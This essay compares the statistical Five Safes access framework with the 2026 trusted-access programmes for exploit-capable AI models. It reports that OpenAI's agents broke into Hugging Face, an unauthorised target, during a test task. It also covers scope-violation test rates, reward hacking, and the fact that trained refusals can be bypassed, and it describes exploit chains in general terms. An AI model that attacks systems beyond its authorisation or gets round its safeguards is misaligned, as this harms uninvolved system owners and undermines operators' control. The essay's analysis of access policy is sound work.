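# The Five Safes and accredited-researcher regimes as a model for access to exploit-capable AI

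## Gated data and gated AI models

The Five Safes is a framework that statistical agencies use to decide whether an outside researcher may work with confidential records. It divides the decision into five parts: the people, the project, the setting, the data and the outputs. In 2026 several AI companies faced a similar decision about their exploit-capable models, which can find serious software flaws and write working attacks on them. They wanted to give security professionals access to these models while keeping criminals out, so they vetted users, as statistical agencies have done for decades.

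### Why agencies hold data they cannot publish

National statistical offices, tax authorities and health services keep records on almost everyone in a country. They mostly publish tables, such as average earnings by region or hospital admissions by age group. These tables are compiled from confidential microdata, which are records about individual people or firms that are detailed enough to identify them.

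Deleting names from records does not always prevent identification. If a row describes a 43-year-old vet with four children in a small town, her neighbours will know whose it is, and they can then read her income and medical history. Firms can be even easier to recognise. A county may have only one cement works, and a competitor could read its costs from the file. An agency can blur the records by rounding ages, merging towns and dropping unusual cases, but the more it blurs them, the less a researcher can learn. A researcher who wants to know whether children who changed school at eleven earned less at thirty needs individual histories covering two decades, because published tables are unlikely to include that comparison.

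Releasing the census file would break the agency's legal promise of secrecy, but the data would be wasted if no researcher could use it. People fill in census forms truthfully partly because of that promise, so a leak could also make them less willing to give the agency accurate answers in future.

Agencies get round this with secure research data centres, which are physical or remote facilities where approved researchers analyse confidential microdata without taking it away. A physical centre may be a locked room with terminals that have no internet connection. With a remote centre, a researcher logs in from her own office and sees the records on her screen while the files stay on the agency's servers. In both cases, staff check results such as averages and regression estimates before she can take them away, to make sure they reveal nothing about an individual. This review is called output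 checking. A table with a cell that counts a single person would probably fail it.

An accredited researcher is someone the agency has formally approved, after checks and training, to use confidential microdata for approved projects. She usually gets access through a sponsoring institution, often a university, which vouches or answers for her.

### Flaws and exploits

In computer security, a flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in software that weakens its security. An exploit is code or a method that uses the flaw to make a system do something its owner did not permit.

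A case from OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows how much work can lie between the two. The flaw was in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. V8 speeds up code by rewriting it and leaving out safety checks that appear unnecessary. In this case it left out a necessary check when converting values to whole numbers, so an undefined value could become an unexpectedly large number. If the code then used that number as a position in an array (a numbered list in memory), V8 might treat the position as valid and leave out the check that it was inside the list.

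To exploit this, an attacker would write code that triggers the sequence, in order to read or overwrite memory belonging to other objects and perhaps run commands. Those commands would still be confined at first, because Chrome runs a page's code in a restricted area called a sandbox, and V8 has its own sandbox inside that one. Escaping the inner sandbox generally requires a second flaw. OpenAI's researchers, working with the company's GPT-5.6-Cyber model, found one and chained the two flaws together.

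They then told Google privately, and Google fixed the bug. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it and delaying publication until they have had time to do so. Before the report, the V8 flaw was a zero-day, a flaw that the software's developers do not know about. Attackers value zero-days because no patch exists. In the work behind Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's researchers used a model to find a zero-day that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for tight security. It let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. They found another, 16 years old, in the video software FFmpeg, on a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem.

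Organisations also pay people to attack them. A penetration test is a simulated attack, done with the owner's permission, that shows how someone might exploit a system's vulnerabilities. A red team also simulates an attacker, but often works for longer than a penetration test and targets the whole organisation, including the staff who watch for intruders.

### One request, two purposes

All of this work is dual use, meaning that the same skill or tool serves both defence and attack. That is true of plenty of technology, but exploits are a harder case because at one stage of the work the defender and the attacker need the same object.

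The stage is proof, which means finding out which of the many suspected flaws that automated searches produce are real. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* reports that Anthropic ran a model over more than 1,000 open-source projects (software whose code anyone may read and reuse) and flagged 23,019 potential vulnerabilities, 6,202 of which it estimated to be high-severity or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of the serious ones and confirmed over 90%. That is a good rate, but up to one serious report in ten was still wrong, and the volunteers who maintain much of this software can't investigate every report.

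A software maintainer can confirm that a flaw is real by running a working exploit against a test copy of the software. The result also shows how severe the flaw is, since one that only crashes a program can wait longer than one that gives an attacker control of the machine. After the repair, the maintainer can run the exploit again to confirm that it fails. An attacker who obtained the same code would need to change very little, perhaps only the address of the target.

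It is also hard to tell from the wording of a request who is asking. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". The person typing it may plan to patch the program, or may have copied it from someone else and be looking for a way in. Requests that sound worse are often no easier to judge. In August OpenAI published several models' responses to a prompt for a tool that bypasses the password store on Apple computers and decrypts the Chrome browser's cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in to websites. A thief would want that tool, but so might a red team under contract to test whether a thief could succeed.

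Companies that sell a model to everyone therefore train it to refuse some requests and add automatic filters that block cyber requests judged risky. These safeguards err on the side of blocking. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on the company's generally available models block most cyber work, including legitimate work. Under a trusted-access programme, the company vets users and gives those who pass a model with reduced cyber safeguards, so that they can do some of the legitimate work that would otherwise be blocked. Because the company can't tell from a request what it is for, it assesses the person and organisation behind it, which puts it in a position somewhat like that of a statistical agency.

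### The trusted-access programmes of 2026

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that could work on its own for hours or days. It was a pilot based on identity checks. Security teams that wanted still more permissive models could express interest in an invitation-only scheme. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in usage credits for defensive work.

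Anthropic, by contrast, announced a model on 7 April, Claude Mythos Preview, that it did not plan to release to the public. Through Project Glasswing, announced the same day, selected organisations could use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic named eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and also gave access to over 40 other organisations. It later put this first group at roughly 50.

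A week after that announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant that is more permissive for vetted users. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the company as shifting from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. OpenAI released the next version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to vetted defenders in a limited preview on 7 May. By then, security testing suggested that the ordinary GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting bugs, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). OpenAI also introduced Daybreak, its broader cybersecurity programme, in May (The Hacker News, 2026).

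On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the membership to about 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware among the industries it wanted to cover better. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It did not name the new members. In SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), Justin Beals, who runs the security start-up Strike Graph, objected that organisations cleared to use such tools become high-value targets themselves. He added that access without continuous compliance checks only slows the risk down. He has a point, because a thief who takes over a member's account does not need to pass the vetting.

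Hand-picking members also limited how many could join. In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, about a thousand times the membership it had just reached. Over the following months, both companies moved towards open applications and access tiers, each with its own permitted work and entry conditions.

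OpenAI split Daybreak in two on 10 August. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models for defensive work, with the automatic filters removed, and Daybreak Red offers models trained specially for security research and testing. OpenAI tested the models on a set of advanced requests it had written, such as chaining exploits together or getting round a login. The general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its filters on and 2.0% through Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, the new model in Red, completed 95.0%. The test is OpenAI's own, but the gap is so wide that it seems safe to infer that Sol's trained refusals, rather than the filters, blocked nearly all requests of this kind.

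Eleven days later Anthropic widened access in another way. It reasoned in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can prompt a model directly. It therefore let business customers run scans with Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, inside a product that returns a list of flaws and suggested repairs. Users cannot ask the model for anything else. The arrangement resembles a data centre that lets researchers leave with a table of results but not the data file.

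By September, vetted defenders were also getting new general-purpose models before the public. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to business users in Daybreak, with a version for paying ChatGPT users to follow, according to The Star's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra model with cyber guardrails* (2026). Google took a similar approach with Gemini 4 Argon at the end of the month. Its Fairwind Program gives vetted defenders that model without cyber guardrails, according to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*.

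On 6 October Anthropic rebuilt its Cyber Verification Program, which had offered a single level of access to its less powerful models. The programme now has three tiers, Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access, all of which include Mythos models. Glasswing's members move into the Specialized tier. Two days later Anthropic (2026) added a Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which provides models and on-site engineers to the people who protect power grids, water systems and transport networks. By early December Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed Claude Mythos 5.2 in all three tiers.

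OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, its fourth security model of the year, on 5 November, at first to a select group of Daybreak Red customers. Researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They had also developed working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them new, in the kernel of Linux, the core software underlying many servers. An attacker who already had an ordinary account on a machine could use such an exploit to take complete control of it. Shao reported that the total was more than five times what researchers had achieved in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol.

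The release also addressed the risk that a model will attack unauthorised targets even when its user is honest. In July, AI agents in OpenAI's test environments had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while working on a task OpenAI had set them. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only the targets a researcher has authorised, and built a test that placed poorly defended, off-limits services around the real assignment. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reports that without any safety instructions the model went out of bounds in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. With instructions, the observed rate fell to zero.

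An AI model can take actions, whereas microdata can only be read, so a model's user may set off an attack on a stranger even with honest intentions. A statistical average is useful and, once checked, harmless, but an exploit that proves a flaw may be what an attacker wants. Security work also tends to be more urgent than research on school records, because an attack may come before a committee can meet. Still, AI companies now ask applicants who they are, whom they work for and what they plan to do, and statistical agencies have long experience of asking the same questions. The open question is which of the agencies' practices would help the AI companies.

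## How the Five Safes framework works

Many agencies now use the same five headings to plan how they vet researchers, train them and check their results, though their methods differ. The headings come from a scheme to let academics study British businesses, and at first there were four.

### From four safes to five

In 2002 the Office for National Statistics (ONS), the UK's statistical agency, held detailed company survey returns that economists wanted to analyse. Access was governed by the Statistics of Trade Act 1947, whose drafters had not foreseen any use for the returns beyond compiling totals. Ritchie and Green's *Frameworks, principles and accreditation in modern data management* describes a legal workaround so complicated that it shut out PhD students, among others. Anonymising the returns would have removed nearly everything useful.

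At the beginning of 2003 the ONS board considered a proposal for a secure research data centre with remote terminals. According to *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework* (Green and Ritchie, 2023), the proposal came with a framework for managing confidential data under four headings: projects, people, settings and outputs. Felix Ritchie, then an economist at ONS, devised the framework and has since written or co-written much of the literature on it, including the main reply to its critics.

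The centre opened in January 2004 as the Virtual Microdata Laboratory. Ritchie (2005), in *Access to business microdata in the UK*, reported that use grew from roughly 10 projects to over 90 in eighteen months. He also gave an aim for each heading. For safe projects, it was to avoid work that would embarrass ONS or damage its ability to produce statistics. Agencies now use that heading much more broadly, also covering ethics, public benefit and what happens to the data when the research ends.

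The laboratory held only detailed records, so its planners did not need a heading for the level of detail. But ONS also published tables and anonymised files, and by 2008 it had added a fifth heading, safe data, so that the framework could cover everything it released. Ritchie (2008), in *Secure access to confidential microdata*, lists all five safes but adds that the laboratory's planners always assumed the data were unsafe. Some American versions still have four safes because the NORC Data Enclave, a remote-access centre in the United States, adopted the framework in 2005, when it had only four.

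People first called the framework the VML security model, after the laboratory. The current name came from New Zealand in about 2012 or 2013. In *Five Safes*, Desai, Ritchie and Welpton thank an unknown New Zealander who typed "felix ritchie Five Safes" into Google.

By then the framework was spreading. The statistical offices of Australia, Canada, Mexico, New Zealand and Norway describe their secure centres in its terms, and France's secure data centre fitted it to its existing rules to make comparison with other countries easier. South Australia wrote the five safes into its Public Sector (Data Sharing) Act 2016. Ritchie's *The 'Five Safes'* finds most of them in the research provisions of the UK's Digital Economy Act 2017, which ONS strongly influenced. Australia's federal government included them in the Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022, but renamed them the Five Data Sharing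 Principles, partly because the word "safe" had confused people outside the field. Putting the framework into law does not guarantee that data will be shared, however. A statutory review in 2025 found that the federal Act had not been effective in achieving its objectives and had embedded the principles in very prescriptive rules.

### The five questions

Under each heading, an agency has a question to answer:

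- Safe projects: Is this an appropriate use of the data? The agency considers the purpose, the law, the ethics and the likely benefit to society.
- Safe people: Can the agency trust the users to handle the data properly? They need the right skills and training, and they need to be likely to follow procedures.
- Safe settings: Does the place or system where they work limit unauthorised use? This covers storage, physical restrictions and the chance that someone will notice a mistake.
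- Safe data: Is the level of detail appropriate? There should be enough for the project to succeed, but no more than it needs.
- Safe outputs: Could the results reveal something confidential about a person or firm?

Ritchie calls projects, people and settings the managerial controls, and data and outputs the statistical ones. An agency uses the managerial controls to influence what people do with the records, and the statistical controls to change or check the information itself.

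The word "safe" is misleading because it sounds like a pass mark. Desai and colleagues describe safety as "a measure, not a state". Under safe data, for instance, an agency judges how easily someone could identify a person in the file. It may approve access even if this would be very easy, provided the other controls are strong enough. Desai and colleagues compare this to judging a meal out, where a Michelin-starred restaurant and a kebab van can both do their job well even though the van's presentation is worse.

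The framework also helps keep meetings focused. In Ritchie's experience, specialists pull the discussion towards their own subjects. Statisticians want to talk about the data, while IT staff want to settle the computer system first. The remedy is to take one question at a time and assume, for the moment, that colleagues can solve the others.

Desai and colleagues argue that a committee considering whether researchers may use a dataset for epidemiology should assume that a suitable computer system exists and judge whether the study is a legitimate use of the data. The choice of system should not affect that judgment, because a better system cannot make an improper study proper. The system's designers, in turn, can assume that users will have whatever training they need.

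Then the agency has to look at the whole plan and check those assumptions. If no suitable system exists, the agency should refuse access. The study is still a proper use of the data, so the committee need not reopen that question when a system becomes available.

### One dataset, released three ways

Green and Ritchie use the example of a single dataset that an agency releases openly, under licence and through a secure research data centre to illustrate how the controls combine. Each entry in their comparison below gives the strength of a control.

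| Control | Open data | Licensed download | Secure research data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | None | Some (online application) | High (a person reviews the application) |
| People | None | Some (licence) | High (compulsory training) |
| Settings | None | Some (online guidance) | High (isolated environment) |
| Outputs | None | None | High (staff review every output) |
| Data | Very high (full anonymisation) | High (for example, little geographical detail) | Minimal (removal of direct identifiers) |

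Suppose the dataset is a survey of people's jobs and pay. Anyone can download the open version, including someone who wants to find out what a neighbour earns. The agency can't control who downloads the file or what they do with it, so it has to blur the data until nobody in it is recognisable.

For the licensed version, a researcher applies online and agrees to conditions on how she will store and use the file. This gives the agency some confidence in her honesty and competence, but it cannot see whether she keeps the file secure, and it does not check her tables before she publishes them. The agency can therefore leave somewhat more detail in the licensed file than in the open one, but it still has to allow for carelessness.

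The agency removes names and other direct identifiers from data used in the secure centre but leaves almost everything else, so a researcher might still recognise someone. This risk is acceptable because the agency has approved her project, trained her, kept the file on its own system and arranged to check whatever she takes out.

Each of the three suits different uses, and agencies often offer several at once. According to Desai and colleagues, the UK's Quarterly Labour Force Survey is available as public tables, as licensed files and through secure centres. Anonymising a file is mostly a one-off expense, and each extra download costs almost nothing. At a secure centre, staff must read an application, train the researcher and check the results for every new user. An open file therefore suits a large audience with simple needs, while a secure centre suits a smaller number of projects that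 need the detail.

An entry marked "none" can mean that a control matters but the agency cannot apply it, which Ritchie distinguishes from a control that is irrelevant. For example, a project's purpose still matters with open data, since somebody may download the file for a bad reason. The agency has accepted that it can't check the purpose, and Ritchie wants it to be open about that.

### Why detail often comes last

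The Data row runs in the opposite direction to the others. This reflects Ritchie's view that safe data is the residual, meaning that an agency should decide how much detail to remove only after it has established who needs the data, for what purpose and where they will work.

The reason is that the controls limit research in different ways. Training and secure computers cost money, and applications take time, but a researcher who puts up with them can still answer her question. If the agency has merged all the towns into regions, she can't study towns at all. Removing detail first may therefore spoil research that stronger controls elsewhere would have made acceptable. Agencies that had spent decades on anonymisation were hard to persuade of this. Desai and colleagues recall that one data owner rejected a paper called "Safe use, not safe data", arguing that data must always be safe.

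Ritchie offers the order as a suggestion, and it has exceptions. For example, a research team may collect its data before working out how to share them. The level of detail in the data is then already fixed, and the other controls have to be adjusted to suit it.

In *'Five Safes' or 'One Plus Four Safes'?*, Ritchie and Tava argue that safe projects should come before the other four safes. They had watched the Australian government consult on its data-sharing law, and most of the worries people raised were about purpose, such as who decides what is in the public interest and what stops a department from reusing the data for something else. They see no reason to take a project further if the agency cannot show that its likely benefits outweigh the costs and reasonable risks. On this view, the agency decides on the purpose first, and the other four safes are ways of carrying out that decision.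 That seems right for a new scheme, but it is hard for the agency to do because, as Ritchie and Tava admit, many of the costs and benefits are impossible to measure.

### Why the safes have no exchange rate

Readers may infer from the table that an agency can trade one control for another at a fixed rate, such as less training for a more secure computer. Steve McEachern of the Australian Data Archive encouraged a similar view in 2015 when he compared the framework to a graphic equaliser, the sliders that adjust bass and treble on a stereo.

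Green and Ritchie think that simple trade-offs of this kind are a mistake. To see why, take only two of the safes, people and settings. A trade-off model assumes that

safe use = f(people, setting)

where f is some rule for combining the two. With such a rule, an agency could score its people and its setting separately, then calculate how much of one makes up for a shortfall in the other. Green and Ritchie argue that the real relationship is closer to

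safe use = f(people | setting, setting | people)

where the vertical bar means "given". An agency can judge how safe its people are only given the setting they work in, and how safe the setting is only given the people who use it. A researcher who has never learned to store files securely is a danger with a copy on her laptop, but much less of one at a terminal that won't let her copy anything.

The setting can also change how people behave, sometimes for the worse. Desai and colleagues describe a case from their own experience in which researchers could use a file only on a restricted server and had to destroy every copy, including backups, at the end of the project. Because the server made backups overnight, the researchers had to upload the data and remove them again every working day to keep the file out of the backups. The rule was supposed to protect the file, but this routine gave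 people more chances to mishandle it.

Moving from one kind of release to another can also change the type of risk. With a licensed file, the agency worries about a lost laptop. A secure centre removes that risk, but a researcher can still remember a figure and walk out with it. Ritchie explained in 2005 that more technology could not solve this problem in the ONS laboratory, so ONS relied on choosing researchers from organisations it trusted, training them and making the penalties credible. Controls can therefore make up for one another, but somebody has to judge whether a control deals with the risk in question.

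Green and Ritchie are equally doubtful about putting numbers on the result. Software can calculate the chance of identifying someone in a file to many decimal places, but the analyst first has to guess what the attacker wants, how much time he has and what he already knows. The models cannot represent some dangers, such as an approved user selling market-sensitive information. Green and Ritchie still find the calculations useful for comparing two versions of a file, but they object to treating the answer as a measurement of how safe the whole arrangement is.

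### The case against the framework

Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts (2020) made the fullest criticism of the framework in *Not fit for Purpose*. They worried that Australia was turning a loose policy tool into law, and that this would blur existing legal limits on disclosing personal information.

Their most basic complaint is that the Five Safes has no testable standard for what counts as safe. One agency may call its researchers safe after a day of training and another after a criminal record check, and both would be using the framework correctly. Cryptographers, by contrast, rate a key of a given length as secure until a certain date against an attacker of a certain strength, a claim others can test.

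Green and Ritchie reply that Culnane and colleagues attack a straw man by reading "safe" as an absolute standard and then showing that no such standard is possible. This is fair to part of Culnane and colleagues' paper, which argues that only deleted data are perfectly safe. But the paper also considers treating safety as a scale and doubts that different organisations could apply one consistently. The reply does not remove that doubt. Green and Ritchie accept that no meaningful measure exists for any of the five safes. They regard this as a strength because it makes decision-makers weigh evidence instead of trusting a dubious score. That is a good argument against a single safety score, but outsiders still have no easy way to tell whether a judgement was made carefully.

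The critics also object that the framework doesn't favor strong technical measures. An agency can delete the names from a file, declare it safe and ignore a method with a mathematical privacy guarantee. Their main example of such a method is differential privacy, which adds controlled random noise to results so that they would look much the same whether or not any one person's record was included. The US Census Bureau adopted it for publishing the 2020 census.

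Ritchie and Green dismiss differential privacy as little better than other ways of adding noise and prone to nonsensical results outside a narrow range of uses. They understate its value, since the other methods generally lack its guarantee. Bailie and Gong (2025) give a stronger reply to the framework's critics in *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context*, pointing out that methods like differential privacy deal with only some aspects of the data and the outputs. If an economist needs to examine individual pay records, adding noise to her published averages does not settle whether she should see those records. The critics are right that the framework permits weak methods where strong ones are available, but the strong methods could not replace the framework.

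Their third complaint is that an agency assesses the risk when it releases the data and may never reassess it, even though someone may later publish another dataset that makes the first one easy to decode. Culnane and colleagues compare this to a cyclist who has a helmet, lights and a bell but has not thought about the traffic. The Five Safes framework allows an agency to repeat its assessment but does not require it to, and Green and Ritchie's reply about the meaning of "safe" does not address this.

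This objection is strongest for open data, because an agency can tighten a secure centre's rules later but cannot recall a file from thousands of computers. It also applies to AI companies. OpenAI released four security models in 2026, so a decision about what a user can safely have may go out of date within months.

Finally, the critics say that the safes can't really make up for one another. They compare the framework to a house of cards rather than a graphic equaliser, because one failure may bring down the rest. They imagine a dishonest user whom the agency has not vetted well. She can describe a respectable project and then do something else, and if she works remotely, she can photograph or record the screen. Output checks do not stop her from leaking what she has seen. Better vetting would not entirely remove the problem, since trusted staff have betrayed even security agencies.

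Both sides agree that the safes depend on one another. Green and Ritchie criticise another author for assuming otherwise, but the confusion comes partly from the 2016 description of the framework by Desai and colleagues, which has a heading that calls the dimensions independent. They meant that planners should be able to consider each question separately, which does not imply that the risks are separate.

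Whether one missing or failed control makes the whole release unsafe depends on the type of release the agency has chosen. Open data has no control over who uses it, which does no harm if the anonymisation is good. In a secure centre the records are nearly complete, so a dishonest researcher who gets in can do real damage, and the critics' comparison to a house falling down is much more convincing. A secure centre is also the type of release most like a trusted-access programme, since both rely on trust in the user.

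Green and Ritchie concede that agencies can use the framework badly. They mention a UK government organisation that declares itself "Five Safes compliant", a phrase they call meaningless. They blame the implementation, not the framework. That is reasonable, but it means that an organisation's use of the Five Safes is not, by itself, evidence that its data are secure.

### Data to researchers, outputs to the public

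Bailie and Gong think much of the argument about the Five Safes confuses two things: a theory that disclosure risk depends on people, projects, settings, data and outputs, and a loose set of guidelines for managing each of them. They say that most critics attack the guidelines, and that the theory is the more useful part.

To make the theory clearer, they divide the sharing of statistics into two flows of information:

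data → people

outputs → general public

Data access can involve two flows of information. In the first, an agency lets a limited group of researchers see detailed records. In the second, results based on those records reach everyone else. Safe people and safe data apply to the first flow, and safe outputs to the second. A secure centre has both flows, with a check between them. An open file has only the second, because the agency publishes it without first giving researchers detailed records.

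The distinction clears up an awkward point in Green and Ritchie's table, where an open file has very strong protection under "data" and none under "outputs". Bailie and Gong do roughly the reverse, because they treat the file as the output and the confidential records behind it as the data. Both descriptions are sensible, but an agency that did not specify which one it was using could easily count the same protection twice or leave it out.

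The two flows also allow arrangements that are hard to place on a line from open to secure. For example, the US Census Bureau created an artificial version of a dataset that links a long-running income survey to tax and social security data. Approved researchers wrote and tested their programs on the artificial data. The bureau then ran the programs on the real data and reviewed the results before releasing them, so researchers could publish findings from confidential records they had never seen.

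Bailie and Gong also offer a way round the complaint that nobody can add up the five safes. They relate the framework to contextual integrity, a theory associated with the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, according to which sharing information respects privacy if it follows the legitimate norms of the situation. A patient expects a clinic to send her test results to a specialist, for example, but not to her employer. On this account, an agency should ask whether people would consider the sharing appropriate, and could use surveys and interviews to find out. This explains why agencies accept more risk for a project of great public value. A pure theory of risk can't explain that, because the project's value doesn't make a leak any less likely. But the agency still needs to know how likely a leak is, because people can hardly judge whether a risk is acceptable without some idea of its size. The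 theory therefore helps agencies assess the purpose of sharing more than its security.

Contextual integrity takes account of who sends the information, but none of the five safes covers the agency sharing the data. The framework is a self-assessment in which the agency judges whether its own plan for sharing data is good enough and takes its own legitimacy for granted. Outside bodies can fill part of this gap, as the UK Statistics Authority does by overseeing accreditation. An AI company that used the five headings to assess its own access programme would start with the same gap.

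### Proposals for more safes

Several groups have tried to fill gaps in the framework by adding more "safes". The Australian Computer Society, a professional body, proposed five in 2019: organisations, lifecycle, outcomes, use and response. Others have suggested one for legal compliance and one for returning results to a clinic that needs to identify and treat the patient.

Green and Ritchie are unconvinced by adding more headings, because the headings start to overlap and it becomes harder to consider each one separately, which is their purpose. They see safe organisations as part of safe people, since in both cases the agency wants to know what skills, training or assurances will make users behave properly. Statistics Canada already assesses the organisation and the individual under one heading. This works as long as the agency remembers to ask about both, because a reliable organisation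 can still employ someone who isn't.

The case for adding "safe response", which covers what an agency does when something goes wrong, is stronger. Green and Ritchie argue that planning for people and IT normally includes a procedure for breaches, though they accept that a separate heading might make organisations face the issue. The five standard questions are all about whether access is acceptable, so an agency could answer every one without deciding who would cut off a user's account after a breach. Having a written plan matters more than whether response counts as a sixth safe or as part of the other five.

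The Australian Computer Society also asked where artificial intelligence belongs in the framework. An AI system might count as one of the people, since it works on the data, as part of the setting, or as an output if researchers have trained it on confidential records and want to remove it. Green and Ritchie leave open the possibility of adding a safe for autonomous systems, but they cite a 2022 review by Emily Jefferson and colleagues, which concluded that the existing five were enough. That review dealt with models trained inside secure centres, which may reveal some of the records they were trained on. With an exploit-capable model, the model's ability to attack is what needs protecting, rather than a set of records.

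## From confidential data to model capability

Under safe data, a statistical agency asks whether a file has the right level of detail for the project. A trusted-access programme gives users a model instead of a file, so the equivalent question is how much the model should be able to do for a given user and which requests it should refuse. Capability can take the place of data in the framework, but it differs from data in what it does, whom it can hurt, how far anyone can make it harmless and who else supplies it.

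### Revealing and acting

Confidential microdata cause harm only when somebody reads them. An exploit-capable model can break into a computer while its user is at lunch.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how little human help such an attack now needs. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so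 the results don't show what the public could do with them. They are more relevant to trusted-access programmes, which exist to relax those safeguards.

Unlike a census file, a model can also take harmful actions that its user never wanted. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that two OpenAI employees discussed the July break-in at Hugging Face at a security conference. They said the company's agents had created a message board and left information there about the vulnerabilities they found, which ultimately helped the agents get in.

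What a model can do also depends on the tools the company connects it to. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red*, a reference page for developers, lists web search, a hosted machine on which GPT-5.6-Cyber can run commands, and a tool for operating a computer. Without those tools, the model could still write an exploit, but a person would have to run it. A company can therefore reduce the risk by removing tools without changing the model, though a customer with some programming skill could connect their own.

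### Who gets hurt

A leaked census file puts the respondents at risk, and the agency needs them to answer the next census.

The people at risk from an exploit-capable model are the owners of flawed systems. Hugging Face, for example, had no part in the task OpenAI had set its agents. A hospital whose network is open to attack may never have heard of the programme that gave the attacker the model, and the company running the programme couldn't list such hospitals. An AI company that harms strangers may face lawsuits and bad publicity, but it doesn't depend on them for anything, whereas a statistical agency needs the public to answer its next census.

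A statistical agency can't ask millions of people for permission each time an economist proposes a study, but the owner of a network can agree to a particular test on a particular date. Both companies' rules rely on this consent, and nearly every description of offensive work includes the word "authorised". Owner consent is a better safeguard than anything an agency can offer the people in its files, provided the company can tell that the owner gave it.

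People who never apply for access to the model can also benefit from the work. Riley reports that Mozilla has fixed many of the 81 serious Firefox flaws that researchers found with GPT-6 Cyber. Anyone who updates the browser gets those fixes.

Owners can also make their systems harder to attack. According to Riley, neither GPT-6 Cyber nor the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own set of challenges. The danger of a model depends partly on the state of other people's software, much as the danger of an anonymised file depends on what an intruder already knows. A published file gets easier to decode as more data about the same people come out, whereas a given model should get less dangerous as owners repair the flaws it can find. However, owners don't always install repairs, and the companies keep releasing stronger models.

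### Taking out the dangerous part

An economist studying pay rarely needs to know anyone's name, so the agency holding the data can delete the names. This makes the file somewhat safer without hindering her research, but a model has nothing similar to delete.

In exploit development, the harmful capability mostly can't be separated from the useful one, because the code that proves a flaw exists can also be used to attack it. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 flaws in a widely used operating system's kernel that could let someone with limited rights on a machine gain greater control of it (privilege escalation). A model that couldn't recognise such flaws would be safer to share but useless for this work.

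Some uses are easier to do without. Anthropic prohibits the following in every tier of its Cyber Verification Program:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which make a system unavailable to its users
- physical-world damage
- extortion
- election interference
- any request with stated malicious intent

Penetration testers don't need to commit extortion to do their work, just as economists don't need names to do theirs. But these bans only restrict uses, and the model has to keep the knowledge that makes those uses possible. An attacker could have used the OpenBSD flaw for a denial-of-service attack, yet Anthropic's researchers could report it only because their model recognised it. The ban on stated malicious intent has a more obvious weakness, since a sensible criminal won't state that intent.

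GPT-6 Cyber comes closer to the equivalent of a dataset with the names removed. Its training to stay within authorised targets takes nothing away from an honest researcher, who never wanted it to enter neighbouring systems. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI also trained it to be more cautious about what users intend and less prone to reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by a route its designers did not want. Staying in scope prevents accidents but does much less to stop a dishonest user, who can name his victim's server as the authorised target.

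Another problem with trained refusals is that they leave the ability in the model, so someone who finds wording that gets round the training can use it. By contrast, when an agency merges towns into regions before publishing a file, it removes the town-level detail, so a reader can't simply look it up. OpenAI's developer page lists fine-tuning (further training by the customer) as unsupported for the Red model, which blocks one way of removing refusals. But the true counterpart of an anonymised file is a weaker model, which is also less useful to defenders.

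### Rivals and downloads

If ONS refuses an economist access to its business survey data, she can't get the same returns from another statistical office. Someone might try to learn a neighbour's income through gossip or a data broker, but only the agency can provide its own file.

AI companies have competitors, and within a month of Mythos Preview one of them had an ordinary model that tested nearly as well. Anyone can also download and run an open-weight model without being vetted, and the developer can't watch what they do with it or take it back.

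Refusing an applicant therefore protects third parties only to the extent that the company's model is better than what the applicant could get elsewhere. That advantage shrinks with time, so a rule that stops an attacker this year may do little next year except hinder defenders. In its case for Daybreak, OpenAI likewise argues that advanced capabilities will spread and that defenders have a narrowing window in which to prepare. This is a good reason to give defenders access early, and also a reason to be strictest with the newest models, because attackers can't get equivalents elsewhere.

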